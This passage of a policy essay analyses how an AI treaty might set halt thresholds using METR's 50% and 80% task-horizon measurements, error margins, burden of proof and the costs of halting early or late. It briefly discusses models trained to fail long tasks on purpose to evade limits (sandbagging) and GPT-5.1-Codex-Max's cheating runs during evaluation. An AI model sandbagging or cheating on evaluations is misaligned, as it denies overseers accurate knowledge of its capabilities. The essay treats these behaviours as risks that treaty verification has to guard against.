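| 10 hours at 50% only | Halt | No halt |
| 2 hours at 80% only | No halt | Halt |
| Either limit | Halt | Halt |
| Both limits | No halt | No halt |

Only the either-limit rule would have halted both versions. A developer who adjusted a model's results on short tasks to lower one figure would tend to raise the other, so it would be hard to keep both down this way.

This advantage is limited, because Barry found a substantial fall in the 50% horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of METR's task set. The longer tasks introduced in November should therefore reduce the effect. A treaty could also correct the curve instead of compensating with a second limit. One of Barry's alternatives multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, an allowance inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once or twice in 200 attempts.

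A second limit also wouldn't catch errors that shift both figures in the same direction. The simplest way to evade any limit would be to train a model to fail long tasks on purpose, which could lower both horizons. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked some of the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, which METR did not independently verify. A treaty would give developers a much stronger motive to hide what a model can do, so inspectors would need access to the training process whichever success rate the treaty used.

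The choice of tasks can also shift both horizons together. Leaving out METR's published tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, and also lowered the 80% horizons of many recent models. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can matter. The 40% drop equals 2.7 months of progress, more than twice the 1.2-month delay from requiring both limits at a slope of 1.

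Negotiators could have inspectors measure success directly at two task lengths instead of fitting a curve to results from all tasks. Inspectors would give the agent one set of tasks that take people about 40 hours and another set that take about 8. The halt would begin when the agent completed half of the 40-hour tasks or 80% of the 8-hour tasks. Failures on five-minute tasks would then affect neither result.

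If each set had 50 tasks and the agent always succeeded or always failed on a given task, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points at 50% success and 6 at 80%. With a slope of 0.8, these errors equal about 1.8 and 2.3 months of progress. Preparing the set of long tasks would be difficult, because timing one person once on each of the 50 would take about 2,000 hours, a full working year, and the tasks would have to stay secret.

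### Halting too early or too late

MIRI argues for setting limits low because nobody knows where the danger begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

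A standard calculation from inventory planning shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that each month of halting too early has a fixed cost, and that each month of halting too late costs $k$ times as much. The total expected cost is lowest if the halt comes when the chance that AI has already become dangerous reaches

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If halting a month too late does nine times as much harm as halting a month too early, the parties should halt once there is a 10% chance that a halt is already needed. If their uncertainty about when it will be needed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, they should halt almost eight months before their best guess. If the two harms are equal, they should halt at their best guess. The calculation assumes that harm grows steadily with each month of error, so it understates the case for caution if a late halt could lead to an irreversible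 catastrophe.

Halting early also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. MIRI warns that a limit set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". If a halt later appeared to result from a measurement error, support for the agreement could also weaken.

Some of the harms of an early halt are easier to limit than those of a late one. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above the limit, so they would lose only future improvements. The parties could also raise a limit that proved too cautious, but they could not be sure of recovering every copy of a dangerous model once a developer had trained it.

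Progress also comes in jumps, which is another reason to halt early. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, introduced about two months later, had one of 12 hours, or 2.4 times as long. If a model just under the 40-hour limit were followed by a similar jump, its successor would have a horizon of about 96 hours. To be reasonably sure that nobody trained a model above 40 hours, the parties would have to stop at about 17 hours, which public models have already passed. The size of the jump between models can matter more than whether the treaty requires a halt when either limit is crossed or only when both are.

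How cautious a threshold is also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil to make developers provide evidence that their models are safe. Under a halt threshold, developers would then have to show that the upper end of the uncertainty interval is below the limit. If governments had to prove danger instead, a halt would require the lower end to be above the limit. A model with an interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's would trigger a 40-hour limit at an estimate of about 7 hours under the first standard and about 91 hours under the second. Those estimates are more than a year of progress apart, so a treaty has to specify the standard of proof as well as the success rate.

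Negotiators would also have to agree in advance on how to score disputed runs. Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating runs as successes and removing the seven possibly faulty tasks raised METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon from 2 hours and 42 minutes to about 5 hours and 15 minutes. A party that wanted to delay a halt would have an incentive to argue for the lower figure, and could do so without falsifying any data.

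### A 50% limit that covers both concerns

A treaty could cite only a 50% limit and set it low enough that a model is likely to reach it before its 80% horizon gets too long. To keep the 80% horizon below 8 hours, the parties would multiply 8 by the lowest ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon that they considered plausible. A ratio of 4 gives a 50% limit of 32 hours. In Zhao's refit of METR's older tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of 3.5, which gives 28 hours. If agents failed at a constant rate, the ratio would be 3.1 and the limit about 25 hours.

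Compared with a 40-hour limit on the 50% horizon, a 32-hour limit would bring the halt forward by 1.2 months and a 28-hour limit by 1.9 months, but the parties would avoid the wider uncertainty at 80% and the extra false alarms of a rule triggered by either limit. The halt would be most premature for a model with a gentle slope. With a slope of 0.6, a 28-hour limit would trigger the halt when the 80% horizon was 2.8 hours, about five and a half months before it reached 8 hours.

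That drawback seems acceptable if the parties also want to prevent harms that require a success rate of only 50% or lower, because they would want an early halt anyway. It would be harder to defend in an agreement that aimed only to stop the nearly complete automation of research. A direct test of research work at a high success rate might suit such an agreement better.

The limits in these examples are also very close to what current models can do. The best public models, at 27 hours, have passed the 25-hour limit and are just below the 28-hour one. Unreleased models have probably passed all three limits. Negotiators who chose such a limit now would in effect be agreeing to an immediate halt. To avoid that, they would have to accept an 80% horizon longer than 8 hours.

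The parties would need to review the number of hours more often than the success rate. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year to revise the limit on computing power, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising such limits as often as every couple of months. At the current doubling time, task horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual meeting would be too slow if the parties found that they had set the number of hours too high.

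Even if a treaty limits only the 50% horizon, inspectors should also publish the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon were more than ten times as long as the 80% horizon, or less than three times as long, inspectors could examine the model's failures on easy tasks and the timing of long tasks. The halt would still apply during this check to a model that had crossed the limit.
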